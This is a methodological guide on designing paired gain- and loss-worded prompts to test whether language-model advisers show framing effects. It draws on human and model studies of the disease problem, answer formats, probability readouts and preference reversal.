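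A version that states both the gains and the losses is a better reference. In the orders example, Plan A becomes "We save exactly 360 of the 900 orders and lose the other 540", and Plan B becomes "There is a 40% chance that we save all 900 orders and lose none, and a 60% chance that we save none and lose all 900". Saving still comes before losing, so the tester also needs a copy that puts the losses first.

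A version that states both outcomes helps to show which wording moves the answers. Suppose a model recommends the sure option in 80% of runs under gain wording, 75% when the prompt states both outcomes, and 45% under loss wording. Loss wording then accounts for 30 points of the 35-point gap between gain and loss wording. The 75% is the model's share with the full description, not a correct share, because either plan is reasonable. Adding this version increases the number of prompts by half, or doubles it if the reversed copy is included, and the framing gap can be calculated without it.

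### Famous scenarios and new ones

The disease problem and its usual results are very probably in language models' training data, because textbooks, articles and websites have described them for more than forty years. A model might therefore recall the expected answer instead of weighing the options. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from four widely used psychological questionnaires, score them correctly, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

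Replacing a prompt's familiar content shows how much of an effect depends on it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested classic experiments in their textbook form and with invented content of the same structure. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group in 46% of trials about lines but 4% of trials about invented strings of symbols. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retold the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, as a plane crash, and most models' answers were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording.

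Familiar content can understate a framing effect as well as exaggerate it. In Bose's framing experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect when the prompt named the experiment, and the effect was larger in invented stories about logistics failures than in the famous disease problem.

A good set therefore includes both famous and new scenarios, with results reported separately for each kind. The famous ones allow comparison with human results and earlier studies, and the new ones are closer to what users will ask. A new scenario needs new numbers as well as a new topic. All four of Chandramouli and Gernand's topics kept the disease problem's 600 units and its sure option of one third, which a model might recognise. Ge and colleagues chose payoffs and probabilities that resembled classic problems without copying them. New scenarios take more work to write and check, and they are no longer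 new once someone publishes them.

Bose's results also suggest leaving out any hint of an experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand told the models they were participating in a decision-making study. That statement doesn't name the framing effect, but a company asking about its orders would never include it in a prompt, so a test of an AI adviser is more realistic without it.

### Advice about a single action

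Many requests for advice don't involve a choice between a sure option and a gamble. For example, a company might ask whether to move its orders to a new supplier. The gain-worded prompt gives a 70% chance that the supplier will deliver on time, and the loss-worded prompt gives a 30% chance that it will not. For these prompts, the program subtracts the probability from 100% and negates the outcome, instead of subtracting the number of orders.

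The outcome has to be a yes or no. If the loss-worded prompt gave a 30% chance of "losing our customers", it would add a consequence that isn't in the gain-worded one. When there is only one proposed action, the tester can't swap options but can still vary the order of the permitted answers. Zhang and colleagues always listed the answers as yes, no and uncertain.

### Positive and negative questions

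The tester can also keep the facts the same and reverse the question, asking "Is this plan acceptable?" in one prompt and "Is this plan unacceptable?" in the other. A consistent adviser will give opposite answers, so the tester needs to recode the answers to the second question before comparing them, counting "no" as "acceptable" and "yes" as "unacceptable".

| "Is it acceptable?" | "Is it unacceptable?" | Judgements after recoding | Consistent? |
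|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Acceptable, acceptable | Yes |
| No | Yes | Unacceptable, unacceptable | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Acceptable, unacceptable | No |
| No | No | Unacceptable, acceptable | No |

Without recoding, a model that said yes to everything would look perfectly stable, even though it contradicted itself on every pair. Recoding leaves an answer of "uncertain" unchanged.

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test 14 language models as judges of text. The models judged whether answers were truthful, sentences grammatical and comments toxic, with 1,000 items for each task. They also judged whether 300 responses to harmful requests gave usable guidance. Every item had a positive question, such as whether a text was toxic, and a negative one, such as whether it was non-toxic.

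All 14 models contradicted themselves on some items. The average rate across the four tasks ran from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study. Random guessing would give 50%, so a model with a higher rate tends to give the same answer to both versions of a question. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, often answered no to both. Chance variation explains little of GPT-5-mini's result, because its answers differed in only 0.8% of cases when Hwang and colleagues ran the same prompt three times. The study is good evidence that reversing a question can change a judgement, but, as Hwang and colleagues note, it did not test gains and losses.

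Recoding works only if the two questions are true opposites. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone in a moral dilemma "should" or "should not" do something. A person who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reject both statements, yet recoding would count the rejection of "should not" as support for the action. Human coders checked 102 responses that the recoding had counted as support and found that 39 did not support the action. Only one of the 39 took the "allowed but not required" view, while 25 opposed the action outright, often in reasoning that contradicted the model's stated answer. A tester who relies on one-word answers should therefore read a sample of the explanations.

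In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, a study of how patients ask about treatments, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" They gave eight models the same clinical trial summaries for both questions in a pair. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then recorded whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain. These categories mean the same thing whichever way the patient asked, so the answers didn't need yes/no recoding.

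Two answers to the same positive question agreed in 76.2% of cases, and answers to a positive and a negative question agreed in 72.0%. Reversing the question therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points, much less than the 24% disagreement between answers to the same question. The drop was larger in four-turn conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view, from 78.4% to 70.7%, compared with 75.4% to 72.4% for single questions. A test that sends every prompt in a fresh conversation would miss this build-up. Yun and colleagues did not systematically check Gemini's readings against human ones, so some of the disagreement may come from Gemini's mistakes.

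Some of their pairs also change more than the wording. In one prompt, the patient's doctor says the treatment will work, and in the other, the doctor says it won't. A doctor's opinion is evidence, so an adviser could reasonably respond to it. "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" are a better pair to copy, because neither question tells the adviser anything new about the treatment.

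## Checking that the two versions are equivalent

Templates control the wording of a pair, but they don't guarantee that both prompts describe the same situation. The record may contain a wrong number, or one template may imply something that the other leaves open. The tester should check every pair before collecting any answers, because someone who has seen the results may look for faults only in the pairs that gave unwelcome results.

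### Numbers, words and readings

A script can check the arithmetic. It reads the numbers from the finished prompts and works out how many orders each option saves and loses, and with what probability. A script that started from the record instead would miss any mistake made by the program that wrote the prompts. For the 900 orders, it should compute these outcomes:

| Sentence in the prompt | Orders saved and lost |
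|---|---|
| We save exactly 360 of the 900 orders | 360 and 540, for certain |
| We lose exactly 540 of the 900 orders | 360 and 540, for certain |
| 40% chance that we save all 900, 60% chance that we save none | 40%: 900 and 0. 60%: 0 and 900 |
| 40% chance that we lose none, 60% chance that we lose all 900 | 40%: 900 and 0. 60%: 0 and 900 |
| Faulty version: 40% chance that we lose all 900, 60% chance that we lose none | 40%: 0 and 900. 60%: 900 and 0 |

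The script rejects the pair if an option's outcomes differ between the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their whole prompt set and confirmed that the two percentages in each pair added up to exactly 100 and that no version of a scenario was missing.

This check assumes that the company loses whatever it doesn't save. That assumption can fail, as it does in the outbreak scenario that Chandramouli and Gernand used. The introduction describes an outbreak "expected to affect 600 people", and under gain wording the sure option saves 200 of them. That prompt doesn't mention deaths, so a reader could suppose that the other 400 fall ill and recover. Under loss wording, 400 people die. A script that only subtracts 200 from 600 would miss this difference and pass the pair.

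After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read extra information, almost all of their remaining framing gap came from this topic. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have recognised a famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. A third possibility is that only one of the two prompts made clear that people would die. Writing "expected to kill 600 people" in the shared introduction would rule that out.

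The next step is to compare the two wordings line by line, most easily with a tool that highlights every difference between two texts. In the order prompts, the only differences should be "save" and "lose", the amounts, and the phrases for all and none. The tester should remove any others, especially words that make an outcome sound better or worse, such as "only" or "as many as". Small words such as "exactly" are easy to miss. In one set of Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases, "exactly 200 people" are saved from the outbreak, while 400 units of equipment are "definitely" lost in the storm. In the other set, "exactly" is in the storm scenario instead. The word narrows what a number can mean, so it should appear in both wordings or in neither.

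A cancer question from Peng and colleagues passes the arithmetic check but fails this one. In the survival version, 50 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and 40 are alive after five years. In the mortality version, 50 die "because of the operation" and 10 of the 50 survivors die within five years. Both versions leave 40 people alive, but only the second attributes the early deaths to the operation. It also lists surgery's later deaths separately, as 10, but gives radiation's deaths as a five-year total of 80. Someone who compares the last figure for surgery with the last figure for radiation sees 40 survivors against 20 in the survival version, and 10 deaths against 80 in the mortality version. Participants leaned slightly more towards radiation in the mortality version, but the design can't show whether this was due to the frame or to the statement that the operation caused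 the deaths.

Two people should then review each pair independently, without seeing the model's answers. Two annotators did this for all 240 of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. They checked that both versions posed the same decision, with the same facts and consequences, and that neither made the outcome sound more severe than the frame required. The researchers revised any scenario that failed and repeated both the automatic and the human checks. They also ruled out any new emotion, recommendation or reason in the conversational rewrites.

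The tester can plant errors in some of the pairs to measure how many the reviewers catch. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of the planted errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors, so the tester should count the errors that both missed.

Reviewers can also read a prompt the same way as the tester and wrongly assume that the model does too. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, accuses decision researchers of making this kind of assumption about participants. He notes that virtually all of them call the disease problem's first programme "certain" without asking participants how they read it.

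The tester should therefore ask the model as well. In a new conversation, the tester gives the model the gain-worded prompt but changes the final question to ask for the smallest and largest number of orders that the company could save under Plan A, and for every possible result of Plan B with its probability. The tester does the same with the loss-worded prompt in another conversation. A model that treats the numbers as exact will answer 360 and 360 for Plan A both times. A model that treats them as minimums will answer 360 and 900 under gain wording but 0 and 360 under loss wording, because losing at least 540 orders means saving at most 360. Asking for both limits keeps the words "at least" out of the question.

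The answers only show how the model reads the options when someone asks about them. It may work out the missing 540 orders to answer this question but ignore them when it recommends a plan. The question also needs a separate conversation, because spelling out both outcomes can weaken a framing effect.

If the model reads an ambiguous sentence differently in the two versions, the tester should rewrite the pair. If the sentence is clear and the model misreads it, for example by reporting 540 lost orders as 540 saved, the tester should keep the pair, because users would receive advice based on the same misreading. The tester can report these errors separately.

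### Whether 200 means exactly 200

Mandel argues that the two wordings of the disease problem are not equivalent. The usual argument for equivalence is that exactly 600 people are at risk, so saving exactly 200 leaves exactly 400 to die. Mandel calls this "proof by arithmetic" and objects that people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. For example, someone who says they have $20 for a taxi isn't lying if they have $30.

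This reading would make the usual pattern of choices reasonable. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, between 200 and 600 people survive. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, between 0 and 200 survive. The gamble's expected number of survivors is 200 in both cases. A person who wants to save as many lives as possible would therefore have good reason to choose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording.

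Mandel tested the idea in an experiment published in 2014. Participants chose between programmes for 600 people at risk in a war-torn region and then reported how they had interpreted the number in the sure option.

| Sure option | "At least" | "Exactly" | "At most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States one number, such as 200 saved | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| States both, such as 200 saved and 400 not saved | 24% | 59% | 17% |

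When the sure option stated one number, the framing effect appeared only among people who had read that number as "at least". When both options were fully described, the wording had no effect on choices.

How people read the numbers also depends on the rest of the scenario. In another experiment, Mandel told participants that only 200 vaccines would be available. Under gain wording, 71% read 200 as "at most 200", and under loss wording, 64% read 400 as "at least 400". These readings agree, because saving at most 200 of the 600 is the same as losing at least 400. An earlier study by Jou, Shanteau and Harris had found no framing effect when the problem included this explanation. Giving a reason for the numbers can therefore make them clearer, provided that both prompts give the same reason.

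In the comparison between readers, people reported their reading after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. They also sorted themselves into the "at least" and "exactly" groups, so the groups could have differed in other ways. A better test is to assign the word "exactly" at random and see whether the framing gap disappears.

Mandel also tested the wording with "exactly" added. Simmons and Nelson (2013) report the results, and their own attempt to replicate them, in *Exactly*, a post on their research-methods blog Data Colada. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16. Each group had only about 38 people, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = .293). A rough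 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap runs from −6 to 38 points, which includes both zero and the original 32-point gap.

Simmons and Nelson used the same procedure with about 98 people per group, recruited online, and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the wording (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word in a classroom version every year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 25% under loss wording. The classroom version had no comparison group without "exactly", so it can't show whether the word reduces the effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect depends on people reading the numbers as "at least". Simmons and Nelson's post links to Mandel's reply to the replication.

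The order prompts avoid this dispute by including "exactly" in both wordings.

### What the sure option leaves out

Saying that exactly 200 people will be saved still leaves out the other 400. Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the sure option in the disease problem states only half of its outcome, while the gamble states both of its possible results. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* (Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could produce the framing effect even in readers who take 200 to mean exactly 200. Under gain wording, only the gamble's description mentions that people might not be saved, so the sure option looks better. Under loss wording, only the gamble's description mentions that people might not die, so the gamble looks better.

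Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared in several studies when the sure option stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not. It also disappeared when the gamble left out one of its two outcomes, so that under gain wording it mentioned only the one-in-three chance of saving everyone.

A study by Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) helps separate the effect of leaving out part of an outcome from the effect of ambiguity about it. As DeKay describes it, they trained participants to fill in whatever an option left out, so everyone knew that 200 saved meant 400 dead. The framing effect did not depend on ambiguity about the missing part. Removing the gamble's zero outcome still eliminated the effect, and removing its other outcome made the effect larger. These results fit fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the options to a simple gist. Under gain wording,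 that gist is a choice between "some people are saved" and "some people are saved or nobody is". On this account, the outcomes an option mentions affect people's choices even when they can work out the rest.

A tester can measure how much of a model's framing gap comes from the missing half by crossing the two wordings with two levels of completeness. In the order example, the sure option has four versions:

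| | Other half omitted | Other half stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | We save exactly 360 of the 900 orders | We save exactly 360 of the 900 orders and do not save the other 540 |
| Loss wording | We lose exactly 540 of the 900 orders | We lose exactly 540 of the 900 orders and do not lose the other 360 |

The gamble already states both outcomes, so it stays the same within each wording. The tester calculates one framing gap for each column. If the missing half causes the whole effect, the gap will appear only in the first column. If the words "save" and "lose" cause the whole effect, the two gaps will be equal. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the part that depends on the omission. Because all four versions include "exactly", reading the numbers as "at least" is unlikely to explain the difference.

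DeKay's experiment with American adults included these four combinations, without the word "exactly". Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all with the same wording and level of completeness. The table gives the share of choices for the sure option.

| | Other half omitted | Other half stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 76.2% | 75.0% |
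| Loss wording | 52.5% | 65.1% |
| Framing gap | 23.7 points | 9.9 points |

Stating both halves removed more than half of the gap, but a statistically significant 9.9 points remained in a sample of 477 people. Most earlier studies found no effect with complete options, but they typically had fewer than 100 people in that comparison, too few to reliably detect a gap of this size. They also mostly took place in other countries.

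Nearly all of the change came from the loss wording. The "at least" account predicts that completing the sure option also makes it less attractive under gain wording, because readers can no longer hope for more than 200 survivors. The share choosing it fell by only about one point. But the standard gain-worded version had only 62 participants, so a fall of several points could have gone unnoticed.

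The complete versions are not perfectly balanced. DeKay found that the data fit best if people treat "400 people will not be saved" as less extreme than "no people will be saved". The milder phrase appears only in the sure option, which makes that option slightly more attractive under gain wording. Under loss wording, the matching phrase "200 people will not die" makes the sure option slightly less attractive. DeKay's estimate implies that complete options should show about 39% of the standard effect, close to the observed 9.9 out of 23.7 points. The estimate came partly from the same data, but the model also performed best on two earlier samples.

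The reference version, in which 360 orders are saved and the other 540 are lost, avoids these negations but combines the gain and loss wordings, so they can't be compared. Druckman used a sentence of this kind in 2001, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. As Kühberger notes, it is unclear whether the second number or the second verb was responsible. The four-version design keeps the verbs separate, so it can be used to distinguish these explanations.

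Choosing which halves to mention can produce almost any result. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), by DeKay and Dou, compared 81 combinations of gain-worded and loss-worded descriptions, and DeKay repeated the experiment with the larger sample. These are four of the comparisons in the repeat:

| Gain-worded options | Loss-worded options | Framing gap |
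|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or 2/3 chance that none are saved | 400 die, or 1/3 chance that none die | 71 points |
| 200 saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved and 2/3 that none are | 400 die, or 1/3 chance that none die and 2/3 that 600 die | 24 points |
| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved and 2/3 that none are | 200 do not die, or 1/3 chance that none die and 2/3 that 600 die | −10 points |
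| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance that 600 die | −41 points |

Every row has a gain wording and a loss wording of the same two programmes, yet the gap ranges from 71 to −41 points. It is large and positive when the gain-worded sure option mentions only good news and the loss-worded one only bad news, and negative when this is reversed. A tester who compares two models, or a model with people, therefore has to state the same parts of each outcome to both. The standard version, in which only the sure option is incomplete, allows comparison with most earlier research. The complete version gives stronger evidence that a model violates description invariance, because it leaves less for a reader to fill in.

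### Probability ranges

In two of Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios, the gamble has "an unknown chance—plausibly between 10% and 50%" of saving everything. With 600 hectares of forest at risk, its expected value is between 60 and 300 hectares, while the sure option saves 200. The two are equal only if the chance is exactly one in three. At the middle of the range, 30%, the gamble saves 180 hectares on average, slightly fewer than the sure option.

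Giving the probability as a range doesn't make the two wordings unequal, because both give the same range. But the model has to use a specific probability, and the wording could affect which one it uses. Suppose it uses 30% under gain wording and 40% under loss wording. The gamble is then worth 180 hectares under gain wording and 240 under loss wording, so a model that ranks options only by expected value would switch from the sure option to the gamble. Its advice would still depend on the wording, but because the wording changed its probability estimate, a remedy aimed at how the model weighs losses would miss the cause.

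The tester can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation for each wording, what probability it would use. This question has the same weakness as the earlier one about outcomes, since the model may not use the figure it gives.

Ranges also introduce a second kind of caution, because many people dislike gambles with unknown probabilities more than gambles with known ones, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. If a model shares that dislike, it may choose the sure option under both wordings, which would make a framing effect hard to detect. Converting the range into words is risky too. Chandramouli and Gernand's extra information for the same scenario calls total loss "Likely (est. 50–90%)", although 50% is only an even chance.

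For these reasons, the main set should use exact probabilities. Real advice often involves ranges, so the tester may also want a separate set that uses them, with its results reported separately. In that set, the sure amount can still be clearly better or worse than the gamble. If the probability is between 10% and 50%, saving 320 hectares for certain always beats the gamble on average, and saving 50 hectares is always worse. Including both versions shows whether the model can compare the options without knowing the exact probability.

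### What a choice of words reveals

Two prompts can describe the same outcomes in full and still differ in what they suggest about the person who wrote them. Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage in 2006. They built on McKenzie and Nelson's 2003 experiments, which found that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A listener can therefore infer from "half empty" what the glass held before. As Kühberger summarises the argument, people tend to describe something by whichever quantity is higher than expected, so "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is more than the speaker expected to save. On this account, a listener who favours the programme because of that wording is responding to real information.

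Prospect theory and information leakage both involve a reference point, but of different kinds. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* stresses that prospect theory describes an individual alone with a problem and ignores communication. In information leakage, the listener learns from the speaker's choice of words what the speaker took as normal, or which option the speaker prefers.

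A speaker's choice of words is evidence of their opinion only if the opinion affects the choice. Suppose that consultants who favour a recovery plan describe it by orders saved 80% of the time, while those who oppose it do so 40% of the time, and that the listener initially considers the two kinds of consultant equally likely. After hearing about orders saved, the chance that the consultant favours the plan is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. After hearing about orders lost, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the consultant had chosen the words by coin toss, both probabilities would stay at 50%.

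Whether this applies to a question for an AI adviser depends on who chose the words and what that person knew. If a patient repeats a surgeon's statement that 90% of people survive an operation, the adviser could reasonably treat the wording as weak evidence of a recommendation, because the surgeon knows a lot about the operation and may have deliberately chosen an encouraging figure. If the patient found the survival rate on a website, the adviser can learn little from the wording about whether the operation is a good idea. If a hospital's software always fills in the mortality rate, the adviser can learn nothing from the wording about a particular patient.

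The argument is also weaker when the prompt already includes the information that the wording might suggest. The order prompts include the fact that the customers will cancel every order if the company does nothing, so the model doesn't need to infer the starting point from "save" or "lose". Both plans use the same verb, so the verb is a poor way to recommend one of them. Leaving out half of the sure option's outcome is a better clue to the speaker's preference, because a speaker who favours a plan might mention only its good side.

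The tester knows that both prompts come from the same person with the same aims, but the model receives only one of them and has no access to that fact. Sher and McKenzie therefore reserve the strictest level of equivalence for descriptions that convey exactly the same evidence, which in practice requires choosing between them at random. Kühberger points out that this rarely happens in ordinary communication, and places the disease problem two levels lower, among descriptions that are equivalent only if one considers the stated outcomes and ignores the social setting.

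A tester can create that strict kind of equivalence by choosing the wording at random and telling the model so. The coin-toss version of the order prompts would add this sentence:

> We tossed a coin to decide whether to describe the plans by orders saved or by orders lost.

For comparison, another version would describe a deliberate choice:

> Our operations director decided to describe the plans by orders saved, not by orders lost.

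The director's sentence swaps "saved" and "lost" in the loss-worded prompt. Both versions of the sentence mention both wordings, which matters because being reminded of the other wording could by itself reduce the framing effect. The coin toss should actually take place so that the sentence is true.

Suppose the framing gap is 30 points when the director chose the wording and 10 points when a coin flip decided it. Then 20 points depend on who chose the wording, as the leakage account predicts. If the gap is 30 points both times, leakage is a poor explanation, unless the model ignored the sentence about the coin. To check this, the tester can ask the model in a new conversation whether the choice of wording gives any information about the plans. Giuliani and colleagues used a similar question with people, who may read a preselected option as an expert's endorsement. They marked one option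 as preselected without saying why, and after participants chose, asked them where they thought the preselection came from.

These extra sentences reveal that wording is under study, so they belong in a test separate from the main set. If attributing the wording to a coin toss removes the gap, the model was drawing a reasonable inference about the speaker, and the tester should not describe the original gap as a simple failure of logic. The same inference could still mislead a patient whose hospital uses a fixed template, because the model would treat the template's wording as a doctor's opinion.

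## Choosing the model settings and the answer to record

Once the pairs have passed these checks, the tester has to decide how much the model may reason before answering and whether to ask for a single letter, a recommendation, a probability, a price or a rating. The same model can look consistent across framings with one answer format and inconsistent with another, so the tester should choose the format that the adviser's users will get, and do so before collecting any answers.

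### Recommendations that can be "uncertain"

FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a test by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on how the tester counts answers. Their 240 scenarios, each presented at four probabilities and in gain, loss and neutral wording, made 2,880 prompts. They ran all seven models at temperature 0, which keeps random variation low. Each answer contained a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, a short explanation, and ratings from 1 to 5 for risk, confidence and "actionability", meaning how strongly the answer supports a particular course of action.

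The main analysis covers 6,644 cases in which a model gave valid answers to all three wordings. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the model answers the two wordings differently, was 32.4% (2,153 cases). Only 42 of those cases (0.63% of all cases) were reversals between yes and no.

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
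| No, or uncertain | Uncertain, or yes | 129 |
| Yes, or no | No, or yes | 42 |

Loss wording moved the advice away from the proposed action in 1,982 of the 2,111 changes that involved "uncertain". Random changes would have gone in each direction about equally often.

Some tools need only two of the three categories. For example, an app might book a treatment when the model answers yes and do nothing otherwise. A change from uncertain to no then makes no difference, so the flip rate falls to between 10.9% and 12.8%, depending on how many of the 129 cases ended in yes. For an app that shows a warning only when the model answers no, the flip rate is between 20.2% and 22.2%. The tester should therefore keep answers separate if they lead to different actions, and can merge the rest.

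The models also differ more on one measure than on the other:

| Model | Any change | Yes/no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

When models could answer yes, no or "uncertain", Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in more than a fifth of cases but never switched between yes and no. GPT-4o-mini switched between yes and no in just 2% of cases. Chandramouli and Gernand, who allowed only the letters A and B, measured a framing gap of 60 points for GPT-4o-mini. The lack of an "uncertain" option may explain only part of this difference, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

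Zhang and colleagues also had three people rate 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters thought responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). The more direct guidance fits the many changes from "uncertain" to "no", because advising against an action is also direct guidance. The raters found no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded.

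The models' own ratings matched these judgements unevenly, with correlations of 0.70 for risk, 0.41 for confidence and 0.31 between actionability and directness. The models stated higher confidence under loss wording, by 0.35 points on average, although the raters found no clear difference. A model's risk rating can therefore supplement its recommendation, but its stated confidence is a poor substitute for having people read the responses. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so even their averages are rough.

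In the order example, the model may answer "no recommendation". The tester should count these answers in the total when calculating the framing gap. Suppose that 100 responses to each wording divide like this:

| Version | Sure option | Gamble | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Loss wording | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The framing gap is 50 − 30 = 20 points. If the tester drops the answers without a recommendation, the shares become 50 of 70 and 30 of 50, and the gap shrinks to 11 points. The smaller gap leaves out the wording's main effect, which was to make the adviser stop recommending a plan.

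### Probabilities behind a steady choice

A choice can stay the same while the model's preference for it weakens. This is easy to see in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text and returns a choice along with a probability for each option. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 1.13.0 a classic framing problem and an edited version, both with equal expected values. They collected 250 responses for each combination of version, wording and option order.

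| Version and wording | Chose the sure option | Approximate probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, gain | 100% | 5% |
| Classic, loss | 97% | 40% |
| Edited, gain | 100% | 31% |
| Edited, loss | 100% | 21% |

The probabilities in the last column follow from the confidence scores that Imperatrice and colleagues report. With two options, Jev's confidence is twice the higher probability minus 1, so 90% confidence in the sure option means a probability of 95% for that option and 5% for the gamble. The exact change they report is a rise of 34.3 points in the classic problem and a fall of 10.7 points in the edited one.

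Jev chooses whichever option has the higher probability. An option whose probability rises from 5% to 40% is still below half, so the choice hardly changes, and a tester who recorded only choices would find framing gaps of 3 and 0 points. Software that uses the probabilities may still treat the two wordings differently. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that acts automatically when an option's probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes the case to a person. On the classic problem, the system would act on Jev's answer under gain wording, where the probability is about 95%, but would pass the case to a person under loss wording, where it is about 60%.

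Averaging the two versions would give a rise of about 12 points, which describes neither of them. There was only one scenario of each kind, so the repeats show that Jev answers these prompts consistently, but they can't predict which way a new scenario would go. It is also unclear what the probabilities mean here, because TypeSafe trains them to match how often answers are correct, and a choice between two equally good programmes has no correct answer. It is safer to treat them as a measure of how strongly Jev leans towards an option.

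With an ordinary language model, the tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A and B if the provider makes them available. Otherwise, the tester can estimate them by repeating the prompt and recording the share of runs that choose each option. The letter probabilities are less useful for a model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning has usually determined the choice by the time it writes the letter, so the probability is close to 0% or 100% and the variation is between runs.

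Stable probability estimates don't guarantee stable advice either. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an investment task in which irrelevant cues changed GPT models' recommendations, although their probability estimates stayed close to correct. Those estimates were about the investment, whereas Jev's probabilities are about which option to pick. A tester who asks an adviser only how likely a plan is to succeed could therefore miss a change in its advice.

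### Choosing and pricing

Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of saving 300 orders and another has a 20% chance of saving 1,200. Both save 240 on average. An adviser might recommend the first plan but put a higher value on the second when asked what each is worth. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern, called preference reversal, in people in the early 1970s. One explanation is that people focus more on the size of the payoff when setting a price and more on the chance of getting it when choosing.

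A 2026 experiment of 25,920 calls found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models chose between two gambles in one conversation and named a selling price for each gamble in two other conversations. With the main prompt format and the lowest reasoning settings, choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time. In 38.9% of cases the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, and in 9.5% they did the opposite. At the highest reasoning settings, disagreement fell to 30.7%. Disagreement was low in a separate set of pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles in general.

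Some of this disagreement is noise. If q is the share of choices for the safer gamble and r is the share of price comparisons that favour it, two independent answers disagree with probability q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. When q and r are both 80%, the model has the same overall preference in both tasks, but its answers still disagree 32% of the time. The difference between q and r is a stricter measure because it is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. This difference averaged 34.2 percentage points at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1 at the highest, so noise explains only a small part of the result.

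A valuation can still be useful in a framing test because it implies a choice. In an example from *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), a person who values an even chance of winning 30 at less than 14 should prefer a guaranteed 14. For the 900 orders, the gain-worded question would ask for the smallest number of orders that a plan with a guaranteed result must save to be as good as the gamble. The loss-worded question would ask for the largest number it could lose and still be as good. If the answers are "330 saved" and "510 lost", the second means 390 saved (900 minus 510), so the wording changed the answer by 60 orders.

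A single question of this kind measures the effect as a number of orders, without a series of prompts at different sure amounts, but it may measure something other than the effect on recommendations. The tester should compare choices with choices and prices with prices, because comparing a gain-worded choice with a loss-worded price would mix framing with preference reversal. A system that both recommends plans and assigns them scores or budgets needs a separate framing test for each type of output.

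### Ratings on a scale

Changing only the answer format can reverse a model's answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which three language models judged whether one business model was better than another. They answered 20 times in each of three formats, which were yes/no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no in the yes/no format but leaned towards yes in the other two. The reasoning model o4-mini was more consistent.

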